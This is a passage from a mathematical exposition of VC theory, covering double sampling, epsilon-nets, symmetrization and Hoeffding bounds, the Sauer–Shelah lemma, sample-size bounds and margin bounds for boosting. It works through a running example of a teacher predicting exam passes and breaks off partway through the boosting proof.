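Another way to get independence is to flip a coin for every point instead of every pair. *Double sampling*, a 2022 chapter by Sariel Har-Peled, starts with a finite set of points and includes each one in the first sample with a fixed small probability, then does the same independently for the second sample. Given that a point is in at least one sample, it is in the second but not the first with probability at most 1/2, by symmetry. So k such points are all in the second sample but not the first with probability at most 2^(−k). The sample sizes are now random, so Har-Peled has to average the number of patterns over the size of the pool, which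 makes the constants worse. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) contains a proof of the same type, which includes each index of a fixed list of points in a random subset with probability 1/2.

### The same step in geometry: ε-nets

Haussler and Welzl (1987), in *ε-nets and simplex range queries*, arrived at this argument from a data storage problem. They wanted to store n points so that a computer could quickly count how many lie on one side of a given plane, without checking every point. Their method needed a small ε-net, which is a set N containing at least one point from every region that holds more than a fraction ε of all the points, where the regions come from some family, such as all half-spaces.

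They proved that if the family has VC dimension d, then

m ≥ max((4/ε)log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)log₂(8d/ε))

random draws form an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ. The total number of points n does not appear in the formula, so the same number of draws is enough for a thousand points or a billion. The proof is the double sampling argument, with points that hit a region in place of errors.

Blumer and colleagues extended the theorem from finite sets of points to arbitrary distributions, where a region counts as large if its probability is greater than ε. For intervals between 0 and 1 under the uniform distribution, the evenly spaced points 0, ε, 2ε and so on form an ε-net. The family of all open sets, which is the class from the earlier example that produces every pattern, has no finite ε-net. Removing any finite set of points from the interval leaves an open set with probability 1 that contains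 none of them.

To apply the theorem to learning, we use the error region of each hypothesis h, which is the set of inputs where h disagrees with the target, the rule that generates the true labels. This region has probability err(h), and h is consistent with S exactly when no training example lies in it. So S is an ε-net for the error regions exactly when every consistent hypothesis has a true error of at most ε, and the event B from the lemma is the event that S is not an ε-net.

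In the teacher's case, where grades are evenly spread and the pass mark is 65, a threshold is wrong about the students whose grades fall between it and 65. With ε = 0.05, the thresholds to rule out are those below 60 and above 70. The sample is an ε-net exactly when it contains a grade between 60 and 65 and another between 65 and 70. For 104 students, the probability that at least one of these is missing is just under 1%. This direct calculation is possible only because the error regions are so simple, whereas the theorem covers any family with finite VC dimension.

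The theorem counts patterns of error regions, while the growth function counts patterns of labels. Blumer and colleagues show that the two numbers are equal. The target is fixed, so converting labels to errors flips the same points for every hypothesis, the ones the target labels 1. For the students with grades 52, 61 and 78, the correct labels are 0, 0, 1. The possible label patterns 111, 011, 001 and 000 become the error patterns 110, 010, 000 and 001.

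This version fixes the target before the draw. A stronger version requires S to be an ε-net for the regions where two hypotheses in H disagree. Any two hypotheses that agree on S then disagree on a new input with probability at most ε, so the same sample works for every possible target in H at once. These regions pick out at most Π(n)² subsets of any n points, because a pair of label patterns determines each subset. The proof in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) uses this bound to show that the family of disagreement regions has VC dimension below 10d. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) relies on nets of this stronger kind, with on the order of (d/ε)ln(1/ε) sampled points.

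### Chosen points, random points and a larger ghost sample

In geometry we can choose the points of a net, but a learner's examples are drawn at random from D. Suppose the inputs fall into 20 equally likely groups. The target labels everything 0, and H contains the target and, for each group, a rule that labels only that group 1. The VC dimension of H is 1. If ε is slightly below 5%, a net needs a point from every group, so 20 points are enough if we choose one from each. Komlós, Pach and Woeginger (1992), in *Almost Tight Bounds for ε-Nets*, proved that for VC dimension 1 a net of max(2, ⌈1/ε⌉ − 1) points always exists, which is also 20 here. But a random sample takes 20 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 72, draws on average to include every group. This is the coupon collector's problem, and *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width* (2026) uses it to show that random sampling requires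 a logarithmic factor that chosen nets of VC dimension 1 do not.

When the VC dimension is 2 or more, choosing the points does not always help. Komlós and colleagues constructed families for which every ε-net has size at least of order (1/ε)log(1/ε). Their families are random, and many natural families have smaller ε-nets. For half-planes, ⌈2/ε⌉ − 1 points are enough, which is 39 when ε = 0.05.

They also improved the upper bound by changing the split. Their ghost sample has g examples instead of m. The number of errors that a hypothesis with true error ε makes on it has a median of at least εg − 1, and it reaches its median with probability at least 1/2. So the ghost sample lemma still holds, again with a factor of 2, if we require εg − 1 errors instead of half the average. Each error in the pool then falls in the ghost part with probability at most g/(m + g), given that the earlier ones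 did. The probability that a pattern has all its errors there is at most

(g/(m + g))^(εg − 1).

With 400 training examples and ε = 0.05, the original requirement of 10 errors gives 2^(−10), about one in a thousand. Requiring 19 errors on a ghost sample of the same size gives 2^(−19), about two in a million. A ghost sample of 3,600 gives 0.9^179, about 6 in a billion. For comparison, a single hypothesis with a true error of 5%, fixed in advance, makes no errors on 400 examples with probability 0.95^400, about 1.2 in a billion. A larger ghost sample also makes the pool larger, so H can produce more patterns on it. The teacher's thresholds produce 4,001 patterns on 4,000 points, compared with 801 on 800.

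## The random split when the chosen hypothesis makes some training errors

In the agnostic case even the best hypothesis usually makes training errors. The bound 2^(−k) no longer applies, because it requires every error in the pool to land in the ghost half. The event C is now that some hypothesis has error rates on S and S′ that differ by at least ε/2. We again fix the pool and one pattern with k errors, and ask how often a random split produces such a gap.

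Suppose a rule is wrong about 40 students in a pool of 200, so m = 100 and k = 40. An average split puts 20 errors in each half. If only 10 land in the training half, the teacher sees a training error of 10%, while the ghost sample error is 30%. This is the gap of 0.2 that the lemma requires for ε = 0.4.

### The exact probability

There are (2m choose m) ways to choose the training half. To get exactly i errors in it, we choose i of the k errors and m − i of the 2m − k correct predictions. So

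P(i errors in S) = (k choose i) · (2m − k choose m − i)/(2m choose m).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes the number of red balls we get when we draw m balls from a bag without putting any back. For i = 0 it equals the product from the previous section.

In the example, the errors split evenly, with 20 in each half, with a probability of 14%. The training half gets 10 or fewer errors with a probability of 0.0325%, about 1 in 3,100. By symmetry, it gets 30 or more with the same probability.

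For a general bound we need a formula that is easier to handle than a sum of such terms. Vapnik and Chervonenkis add up the probabilities of all i for which |2i − k| is at least εm/2, and state that the total is at most

2e^(−ε²m/8),

whatever k is. They omit the derivation, which they call "a simple but long computation". Swapping within pairs gives a short one.

### Hoeffding's inequality over the swaps

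We fix the pairs as in the previous section. For each pair, the difference in errors is 1 if the hypothesis is wrong only on the ghost example, −1 if it is wrong only on the training example, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two examples changes the sign of the difference. If we flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, the m differences are independent and each has expected value 0. Their average is the error on S′ minus the error on S.

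Hoeffding's inequality also applies to terms like these. If m independent terms each lie in an interval of width w, their average exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²/w²). Here the interval runs from −1 to 1, so w = 2, and the gap is t = ε/2. The bound is therefore e^(−2m(ε/2)²/4) = e^(−ε²m/8). The same bound holds for a gap in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2 in front.

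This calculation does not depend on how the errors are distributed among the pairs, so the bound holds for every pairing of the pool and therefore for a completely random split.

In the example, the one-sided bound is e^(−2), or 13.5%, which is more than 400 times the true value of 0.0325%.

### Drawing without replacement

Hoeffding's inequality can also be applied to the random split without pairing the examples. The error on the whole pool is the average of the errors on the two halves, so if those errors differ by ε/2, the error on the training half differs from the pool's by ε/4. In the example, the pool has an error of 20% and the training half 10%. If the m training examples were independent draws from the pool, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the probability of a gap this large by e^(−2m(ε/4)²), which is again e^(−ε²m/8).

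Seldin handles the dependence between the draws with a result from Hoeffding's 1963 paper. The average of any continuous convex function of the sum of the draws is no larger without replacement than with replacement. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of an exponential function of the sum, and exponential functions are convex, so the bound also holds without replacement. Intuitively, when drawing without replacement, later draws tend to offset an early excess or shortage of errors. If the first 50 students contain only 5 of the 40 errors, the other 150 contain 35, and the chance that the next student is an error rises from 20% to 23%.

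A third derivation uses only the ordinary Hoeffding inequality for independent flips. Lin and Abu-Mostafa (2008), in *Proof of the VC Inequality*, imagine that each of the 2m predictions is an error independently with probability k/(2m). Given exactly k errors, all arrangements are equally likely, so the number in the training half has the hypergeometric distribution. Fixing the total makes uneven splits rarer. If k = 40, for example, ten errors in the training half require 30 in the ghost half, which is less likely than 20. The conditional probability of a large deviation is therefore at most the unconditional one, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds.

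The example shows how much each step loosens the bound. The exact probability of at most 10 or at least 30 errors in the training half is 0.065%. Without the condition on the total, the probability is 1.7%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 27%.

### Counting only the pairs that matter

It is easier to see where the swap argument is loose than where the other two are. We allowed all 100 differences to be 1 or −1, but a pair on which the hypothesis makes no errors has a difference of 0 however the coin lands. With 40 errors in the pool, at most 40 pairs can have a nonzero difference.

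Let r be the number of pairs with exactly one error. Hoeffding's inequality for r random signs says that the ghost half has at least t more errors than the training half with probability at most

e^(−t²/(2r)).

For t = 20 and r = 100 this is e^(−2), as before. For r = 40 it is e^(−5), about 0.7%, so taking the number of errors into account reduces the bound by a factor of 20. The rest of the loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality itself and from errors that share a pair:

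| Method | Probability of at most 10 of the 40 errors in the training half |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, all 100 pairs | at most 13.5% |
| Hoeffding, 40 pairs | at most 0.67% |
| Exact count of coin flips, if the 40 errors are in 40 different pairs | 0.11% |
| Exact hypergeometric value | 0.0325% |

The hypergeometric value is smaller than the one above it because a random pairing usually pairs some errors with each other. On average, only about 32 pairs contain exactly one error. If there are 32 such pairs and four pairs with two errors each, the training half always gets four errors from the four pairs. It then has at most ten errors in total only if it gets at most six of the other 32, which has a probability of 0.027%.

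Leboeuf and colleagues evaluate the hypergeometric tail exactly by computer and use it in place of the formula. But the exponential form shows how the probability depends on the number of errors, which leads to a better kind of guarantee.

### A gap that shrinks with the error

Write p for the error of the hypothesis on the whole pool, k/(2m). Since r is at most k = 2mp, a gap of t/m between the two halves has a probability of at most

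e^(−m·gap²/(4p)).

The same gap is much less likely when p is small. To keep the probability the same for every pattern, we can allow each one a gap proportional to √p. For example, with m = 10,000 the bound equals e^(−16) for a gap of 4 percentage points if p is 25%, and for a gap of only 0.8 points if p is 1%. A uniform bound uses a single ε for all hypotheses, so ε has to be large enough for those with an error near one half and is larger than necessary for those that are almost always right.

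The solution is to divide the gap by the square root of the error before taking the union bound. The resulting inequality for the true error is usually named after Vapnik:

P(some h in H has err(h) − err_S(h) > η√err(h)) ≤ 4Π(2m)e^(−η²m/4).

Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, trace it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book, and credit these constants to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, who gave a short proof in 1993. The proof has the same structure as before:

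1. Suppose some hypothesis has err(h) − err_S(h) > η√err(h). Then its true error is above η². If η²m is less than 1, the bound is above 1 and there is nothing to prove, so we can assume that the true error is above 1/m. By Greenberg and Mohri's result, the error on S′ is then at least the true error with probability above 1/4.
2. When this happens, (err_S′(h) − err_S(h))/√p is also greater than η, where p is the average of the errors on the two samples. To see this, note that (x − a)/√((x + a)/2) grows with x. It exceeds η when x is the true error and a the training error, because (x + a)/2 is then smaller than the true error. Replacing the true error with the larger error on S′ can only increase it.
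3. For a fixed pattern, a random swap produces a gap above η√p with probability at most e^(−m·η²p/(4p)) = e^(−η²m/4). The p cancels, so all patterns have the same bound, and we can add them up.

In the example, the gap is 0.2 and p is 0.2, so η² is 0.2 and the bound is e^(−5), the value we found by counting pairs.

### How the two rates join

Vapnik's inequality contains the unknown true error on both sides, but we can solve it. Write A for η², and choose it so that the right-hand side equals δ, which gives A = (4/m)ln(4Π(2m)/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H then satisfies err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √(A·err(h)). This is a quadratic inequality in √err(h), and solving it gives

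err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √(A·err_S(h)) + A.

If the hypothesis makes no training errors, only A remains, and it falls roughly as 1/m. If the training error is substantial, the middle term dominates and falls roughly as 1/√m. The same inequality therefore gives a sample size on the order of 1/ε for consistent hypotheses and 1/ε² for hypotheses with many training errors. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which case applies.

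Suppose the teacher has 10,000 students and δ is 0.01. The threshold rules produce at most 20,001 patterns on 20,000 points, so A is about 0.0064. The table shows the largest gap between true and training error that the bounds allow, using the exact solution of the quadratic. For a fair comparison, the middle column also uses the ghost sample lemma that keeps the whole gap.

| Training error | Largest gap, same ε for all hypotheses (percentage points) | Largest gap by Vapnik's inequality (percentage points) |
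|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The relative bound is almost nine times tighter for a threshold with no training errors. It is slightly looser only when the training error is near one half, where a rule is hardly better than a coin toss.

To get a guarantee for the ERM hypothesis, we compare it with h*, the hypothesis with the lowest true error in H. Bartlett and Lugosi show that the ERM hypothesis is within ε of h* once the sample size reaches the order of

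the larger of err(h*)/ε² and 1/ε,

times a logarithmic factor for the number of patterns and for δ. The two terms are equal when err(h*) = ε. For ε = 0.05, the second term is 20. If the best threshold has a true error of 1%, the first term is only 4, so the problem is about as easy as a realisable one. If the best threshold has a true error of 30%, the first term is 120, and the teacher needs about six times as much data. Realisability is therefore not an all-or-nothing condition. What matters is whether the best error in the class is small compared with the accuracy we want.

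Summaries of the theory usually give only the two extremes. For example, *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) quotes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for the agnostic case and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε for the realisable case, where d is the VC dimension. The realisable figure is for learners that may return a hypothesis outside H. The agnostic figure has to hold for the worst distribution, where err(h*) may be close to one half.

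### Losses between 0 and 1

Bartlett and Lugosi also extend the inequality to predictions that are not simply right or wrong. If the teacher predicted the exam score itself, the loss on a student could be the size of the mistake divided by the maximum score, which can be any number between 0 and 1. There may then be infinitely many lists of losses on the pool. They therefore allow a small tolerance α and count only as many lists as are needed to come within α/4 of every possible list at every point of the pool. This count, called a covering number, replaces the number of patterns.

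The tolerance also appears in the result. Their inequality bounds the probability that the gap exceeds α + η√err(h), where err(h) is now the average loss, by twice the expected covering number times e^(−η²m/4), provided that m is at least 1/α². The factor is 2 instead of 4 because they use the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality for the ghost sample, which loses α/2 of the gap.

The swap step still works for losses between 0 and 1 because the squared difference between two such losses is never more than their sum. For example, a pair with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 contributes 0.04 to the sum of squares in Hoeffding's bound, which is less than their sum of 0.4. The total loss on the pool can therefore replace the number of errors k.

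### A training error that is too low by a constant factor

We can also express the relative bound as a ratio. If err(h) is above ε and the training error is at most (1 − γ)err(h), the gap is at least γ·err(h), which is more than γ√ε·√err(h). Setting η = γ√ε in Vapnik's inequality bounds the probability that H contains such a hypothesis. Blumer and colleagues derive this version in their 1989 paper, with a slightly larger constant in front:

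8Π(2m)e^(−γ²εm/4).

For a single hypothesis with true error ε, fixed in advance, Chernoff's bound is e^(−γ²εm/2). Extending it to the whole class therefore halves the exponent and multiplies the bound by 8Π(2m).

With γ = 1, the training error has to be zero, which is the realisable case. The exponent is then εm/4, compared with about 0.35εm from the direct argument in the previous section, so the general theorem is a little weaker in this case. With γ = 1/2, the theorem implies that if a learner accepts only hypotheses with a training error of at most ε/2, the one it returns will, with high probability, have a true error of at most ε. For threshold rules with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 5,100 examples. The theorem doesn't require realisability, but H may not contain a hypothesis with such a low training error, and the learner then has nothing to return.

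The agnostic case needs more examples because γ can be small. If the true error is 25% and we want to detect a training error of 20% as too low, γ is only 0.2. The sample size grows like 1/(γ²·err(h)). Since γ is the gap divided by the true error, this equals err(h)/gap², the same expression as in the bound for the ERM hypothesis.

### Using the bound to certify a prediction

We usually want to know whether we can trust a low training error, but the same lemma also guarantees that bad hypotheses will make many training errors. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to study when a few training examples can prove that a prediction is right.

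Suppose the teacher has to justify a prediction that a student with an average of 75 will pass. If the true rule is a threshold and all the recorded results are correct, one student with a lower average who passed is enough. If up to b of the records might be wrong, the teacher needs b + 1 such students, because every threshold that fails the student with 75 must then disagree with more than b records. In general, a set of examples certifies a label if every hypothesis in H that gives the other label makes more than b errors on the set.

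How much data this takes depends on how wrong a hypothesis has to be in order to mislabel the point. In the teacher's case, where grades are evenly spread and the pass mark is 65, a threshold that fails a student with 75 must have a true error of at least 10%. For a student with 66, a threshold with a true error of just over 1% is enough. Let ε be this lowest possible error. Blum and colleagues prove that a sample labelled by the target certifies the point with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is on the order of

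(b + d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

It is enough to show that, with high probability, every hypothesis with true error at least ε makes more than εm/4 training errors, and so more than b when m is at least 4b/ε. For a finite class, this follows from Chernoff's bound and a union bound. Each fixed hypothesis with true error at least ε makes εm/2 or fewer training errors with probability at most e^(−εm/8), and summing over the class bounds the probability that any of them does.

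For an infinite class, the proof uses a slightly different form of the ghost sample lemma. If m ≥ 6/ε, the probability that some hypothesis with true error at least ε makes at most εm/4 errors on S is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes at most εm/4 errors on S and at least εm/2 on S′.

They then fix the pool and swap within pairs. At most εm/4 pairs can contain two errors, since each puts one error in S. At least εm/2 pairs must contain an error, since S′ must have at least that many errors. So at least εm/4 pairs contain exactly one error. They conclude that all of these errors must go to S′, which would have probability at most 2^(−εm/4).

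This last step is wrong, because S can contain some errors. Suppose εm is 40 and the pool has 30 pairs with exactly one error and none with two. The event happens if S gets 10 of the errors and S′ gets 20. The probability that S gets at most 10 is 4.9%, whereas 2^(−10) is about 0.1%.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the random swaps repairs the proof. The event requires S′ to have at least εm/4 more errors than S. If at most 3εm/4 pairs contain exactly one error, the bound e^(−t²/(2r)) with t = εm/4 is at most e^(−εm/24). With more such pairs, the event still allows S at most εm/4 of their errors, so the required difference grows with the number of pairs and the same bound holds. The theorem therefore still holds, with different constants.

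Vapnik's inequality gives a better constant. A hypothesis with a true error of at least ε and at most εm/4 training errors has a training error of at most a quarter of its true error, which is the case γ = 3/4 in the theorem by Blumer and colleagues. The exponent is then 9εm/64, more than three times εm/24. For the student with 75, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the repaired proof requires about 3,390 examples and Vapnik's inequality about 1,020. With 1,020 students, every threshold that fails this student disagrees with more than 25 of the records, so the certificate holds even if the teacher allows for 25 wrong records.

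The guarantee covers all hypotheses with a true error of at least ε at once, so, as Blum and colleagues point out, one sample is enough to certify the prediction at every point whose lowest possible error is at least ε. The same sample of 1,020 students is therefore enough to certify the predictions for everyone with an average of at least 75 or at most 55.

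## Counting patterns, the union bound and the sample size it gives

A random split of the pool rarely makes any one pattern misleading. Hypotheses with the same pattern make the event C happen together or not at all, so for a fixed pool the union bound needs only one term per pattern, even if H is infinite:

P(C, given the pool) ≤ (number of patterns on the pool) × (largest probability for any one pattern).

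In this step, Vapnik and Chervonenkis choose one hypothesis for each pattern. This is valid because the pool determines the patterns and the split is still random given the pool.

The number of patterns varies from pool to pool. The simplest way to get a bound that holds for every D is to use the growth function Π(2m), but the average number over random pools would also work, as the next section shows.

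### Growth function and VC dimension

Threshold rules have Π(n) = n + 1. Suppose instead that each hypothesis labels the grades inside some interval 1 and all others 0. On n different grades, the first and last student with the label 1 determine the whole pattern. There are n(n + 1)/2 ways to choose them, and one more pattern has no 1s, so Π(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1.

The growth function Π(n) is a maximum over all sets of n points. Seldin points out that a single set is enough to prove a lower bound on it, but an upper bound requires an argument that covers every set. For example, half-planes produce only six patterns on three points in a row, because they cannot label only the middle point 1 or only the middle point 0. They produce all eight on the corners of a triangle, so Π(3) = 8.

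A class H shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2^n patterns on them. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals shatter any two points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Blumer and colleagues extend this to unions of up to s intervals, which have VC dimension 2s, and to rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. In the plane, such rectangles shatter the midpoints of the four sides of a square. For any five points, we can take the smallest such rectangle that contains them and pick one point on each side. Any rectangle that contains the picked points also contains the rest, so these rectangles cannot shatter five points and their VC dimension is 4.

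A finite class needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter d points, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. It can be much smaller. Rounding the teacher's thresholds to one decimal place leaves about a thousand of them, but their VC dimension is still 1.

| Class | VC dimension | Patterns on n points, at most | On 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | n + 1 | 11 |
| Intervals | 2 | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 56 |
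| Half-planes | 3 | n² − n + 2 | 92 |
| Unions of up to two intervals | 4 | 1 + n + C(n,2) + C(n,3) + C(n,4) | 386 |
| All finite unions of intervals | infinite | 2^n | 1,024 |

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of n points.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension only tells us when a class stops producing every pattern. In principle, a class that just fails to shatter any 11 points might still produce nearly all patterns on 1,000 points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out. If H has VC dimension d, then

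Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d).

Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published this bound independently in 1972, Sauer in work on set systems and Shelah in mathematical logic. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved a slightly weaker version in 1971, with a polynomial of degree d + 1 instead of d. For thresholds, their version bounds the number of patterns by roughly n²/2 instead of n + 1.

We prove the lemma by induction on n for any collection of patterns on n points, whether or not it comes from a class of hypotheses. Let Φ_d(n) be the sum on the right. If n = 0, there is only the empty pattern, and Φ_d(0) = 1. If d = 0, the collection cannot give both labels to any point, so it contains only one pattern, and Φ_0(n) = 1.

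For larger n and d, we delete the last point from every pattern:

1. Some of the shortened patterns come from one full pattern and others from two, which differ only on the deleted point. So the number of full patterns equals the number of shortened patterns plus the number of shortened patterns that come from two.
2. The shortened patterns are patterns on n − 1 points with VC dimension at most d, so by induction there are at most Φ_d(n − 1) of them.
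3. Consider the shortened patterns that come from two full patterns. If they shatter a set of k points, the full patterns shatter that set together with the deleted point, because both labels are available there. So k + 1 is at most d, and by induction there are at most Φ_{d−1}(n − 1) of these patterns.
4. The total is at most Φ_d(n − 1) + Φ_{d−1}(n − 1). This equals Φ_d(n), because C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1) = C(n, i).

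For the students with grades 52, 61 and 78, the threshold rules give the patterns 111, 011, 001 and 000. Without the third student, these become 11, 01 and 00. Only 00 comes from two full patterns, so there are 3 + 1 = 4 full patterns.

Thresholds, intervals and unions of two intervals all reach the bound in the lemma. Half-planes produce at most 92 patterns on ten points, fewer than the 176 the lemma allows.

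The sum is awkward to work with, so we usually replace it with a power. For n ≥ d, the number d/n is at most 1, and multiplying each term C(n,i) by (n/d)^d·(d/n)^i does not make it smaller when i ≤ d. Therefore

Φ_d(n) ≤ (n/d)^d · (sum of C(n,i)(d/n)^i over all i) = (n/d)^d · (1 + d/n)^n ≤ (en/d)^d,

where the equality is the binomial theorem.

So the growth function either equals 2^n for every n or stays below a polynomial of degree d. With d = 10, a class may produce all 1,024 patterns on 10 points and up to 59% of all patterns on 20 points. On 100 points it produces at most 1.9 · 10^13 of the 1.3 · 10^30 patterns. The union bound works for large samples because the number of terms grows like a power of m, while the probability of each term falls exponentially.

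### The two theorems

For consistent hypotheses, the ghost sample lemma gives a factor of 2, the union bound gives Π(2m), and the random split gives 2^(−εm/2). Together they show that

P(some hypothesis in H is consistent with S and has true error above ε) ≤ 2Π(2m)2^(−εm/2).

For the gap between training and true error, the lemma again gives 2 and the union bound Π(2m). The split gives 2e^(−ε²m/8), where the 2 covers gaps in both directions. So

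P(some hypothesis in H has training and true errors more than ε apart) ≤ 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8).

The first theorem covers every algorithm that returns a consistent hypothesis from H. Half-spaces in k dimensions, for example, have VC dimension k + 1. Blumer and colleagues apply the theorem to linear programming and to the perceptron algorithm, which corrects a separating plane one mistake at a time.

The second theorem also bounds the excess error of an ERM, the amount by which the true error of the hypothesis ĥ it returns exceeds that of h*, the best hypothesis in H. As in the finite case, the excess is at most 2ε if no hypothesis has a gap above ε. If we set the right-hand side of the theorem equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

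err(ĥ) − err(h*) ≤ 2√(8 ln(4Π(2m)/δ)/m).

For the teacher with 10,000 students and δ = 0.01, this is 22.6 percentage points, which is of little use. But h* depends only on D, so we can bound its gap with Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis instead of a uniform bound. For ĥ, only a training error that is too low matters, so we can use the version of the ghost sample lemma that keeps the whole gap, which gives the bound 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/2). If we allow each bound to fail with probability 0.005, the gap is at most 5.8 points for ĥ and 1.6 for h*. The ERM threshold's error is then within 7.4 points of the best threshold's, about a third of the original figure.

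### Solving for the sample size

How many examples does the first theorem require? By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d. To make the bound at most δ, it is enough that

εm/2 ≥ d·log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ).

Here m appears on both sides, so we cannot simply solve for it. Blumer and colleagues get a formula by splitting the left side into two equal parts, one for each term on the right:

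1. The confidence term requires εm/4 ≥ log₂(2/δ), which means m ≥ (4/ε)log₂(2/δ).
2. The pattern term requires εm/4 ≥ d·log₂(2em/d). They try m = (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε). The left side is then d·log₂((13/ε)²), and the right side is d·log₂((16e/ε)·log₂(13/ε)).
3. The inequality therefore holds if 169/(16eε) ≥ log₂(13/ε). At ε = 1 the two sides are 3.89 and 3.70, and for smaller ε the left side grows faster. With 12 in place of 13 it would fail at ε = 1.
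4. If the inequality in step 2 holds at this m, it also holds for every larger m, because a linear function eventually outgrows a logarithm and this m is already past the point where that happens.

So a sample of size

m ≥ max((4/ε)log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε))

is enough. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 213 and the second is 5,618.

Solving the original inequality numerically gives m = 2,144, so the closed formula's sample size is 2.6 times as large as the inequality requires. Most of the excess comes from splitting the left side, εm/2, equally between the patterns and the confidence term. At m = 2,144 the left side is about 107, of which the patterns use 102 and the confidence term 5. Reserving half of it for the confidence term raises m to 4,503. The simplified expression log₂(13/ε) accounts for the rest of the excess. Replacing the sum of binomial coefficients with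 (2em/d)^d has a much smaller effect, raising m from 2,075 to 2,144.

The second theorem requires far more data. For the same d, ε and δ, 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8) does not fall below 0.05 until m = 89,880. The one-sided version that keeps the whole gap requires m = 19,404.

The first theorem requires larger samples than the direct proofs for thresholds and rectangles. For the teacher's thresholds in the realisable case, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it requires 726 students, while the direct calculation with grades on either side of the pass mark required 104. For rectangles with the same ε and δ, the numbers are 2,148 and 480. The direct proofs only work for those classes, but the theorem also covers circles and half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, and tilted rectangles, which have finite VC dimension because each is the intersection of four half-planes.

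### Where the logarithm enters

The sample size grows somewhat faster than 1/ε. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05:

| ε | m from solving the inequality | m from the closed formula | ε × m, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,144 | 5,618 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 28,949 | 82,755 | 289 |
| 0.001 | 362,404 | 1,093,298 | 362 |

The last column rises by about 74 each time ε falls by a factor of ten, so m grows faster than 1/ε.

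The log(1/ε) factor in the sample size comes from the term d·log₂(2em/d), which comes from counting patterns on the whole pool. A smaller ε requires a larger sample, so the pool grows and H produces more patterns on it. The union bound then has more terms, which requires a still larger sample. When m is roughly d/ε, 2em/d is roughly a constant times 1/ε, so its logarithm grows like log(1/ε).

By contrast, a class of 1,024 hypotheses produces at most 2^10 patterns, however large the pool is. In the same inequality, d·log₂(2em/d) becomes 10, and m = 307 is enough for ε = 0.1. The logarithm thus comes from the union bound over a pool that grows with 1/ε. We discuss later whether a learner needs the extra data.

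### Real-valued predictions and covers

If the teacher predicts the exam score itself, a covering number replaces the number of patterns, as in Bartlett and Lugosi's inequality. For example, we scale grades and scores to lie between 0 and 1, and let hypothesis w predict w times the homework grade, for any w between 0 and 1. The loss is the distance between the predicted and the actual score.

We get a cover by rounding w to the nearest of the 40 values 0.0125, 0.0375, and so on up to 0.9875. Every w is within 0.0125 of one of these values, and grades are at most 1, so rounding changes no loss on the pool by more than 0.0125. The 40 lists of losses therefore cover all the others with a tolerance of τ = 0.0125.

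The union bound now runs over the cover. If the average losses of some hypothesis on the two halves differ by at least ε/2, those of its stand-in differ by at least ε/2 − 2τ. With τ = ε/8, this leaves a gap of ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality over the random swaps then gives

4N·e^(−ε²m/32),

where N is the size of the cover. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 40, this requires 25,827 examples.

A finer grid gives a better bound here, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the cover's size but with the inverse square of the gap. With τ = ε/32, the cover has 160 members instead of 40, but we keep 7/8 of the gap instead of half, and 9,882 examples are enough.

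The rounding takes place only in the proof. The learner may return any w, and the guarantee applies to that w, not its rounded version. Rounding the thresholds in advance would instead change the class.

### Weighted votes

Rounding the outputs directly does not work in boosting. A boosting algorithm such as AdaBoost trains a sequence of weak hypotheses, each only slightly better than a coin toss, and combines them in a weighted vote. With labels −1 and 1, the vote is a weighted average f(x) of the outputs h(x), with weights that add up to 1, and the prediction is the sign of f(x). The margin on an example with label y is y·f(x). It is positive if the prediction is right, and close to 1 if hypotheses with nearly all the weight predict y.

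There may be far too many sign patterns on the pool for a useful union bound. For example, votes among thresholds in both directions can produce every pattern on any set of distinct grades. We therefore have to use the margins. For a class H of VC dimension d, Larsen and Ritzert prove in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) that on the order of d/γ² + ln(1/δ) training examples are enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every vote with a margin of at least γ on all of them has a true error of at most 1/200.

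The difficulty is that a large margin on S says nothing about the ghost half. There f(x) may be almost 0, and the slightest rounding could flip its sign. Larsen and Ritzert replace f by a random smaller vote g. They draw t hypotheses with probabilities equal to their weights in f, discard each one with probability 1/2, and average the rest. The proof then has four steps:

1. The vote g is usually close to f. If f has margin at least γ on all of S and t is at least 1024/γ², a random g is wrong on at most 1/1200 of S on average. The true error of f is at most three times the average true error of g.
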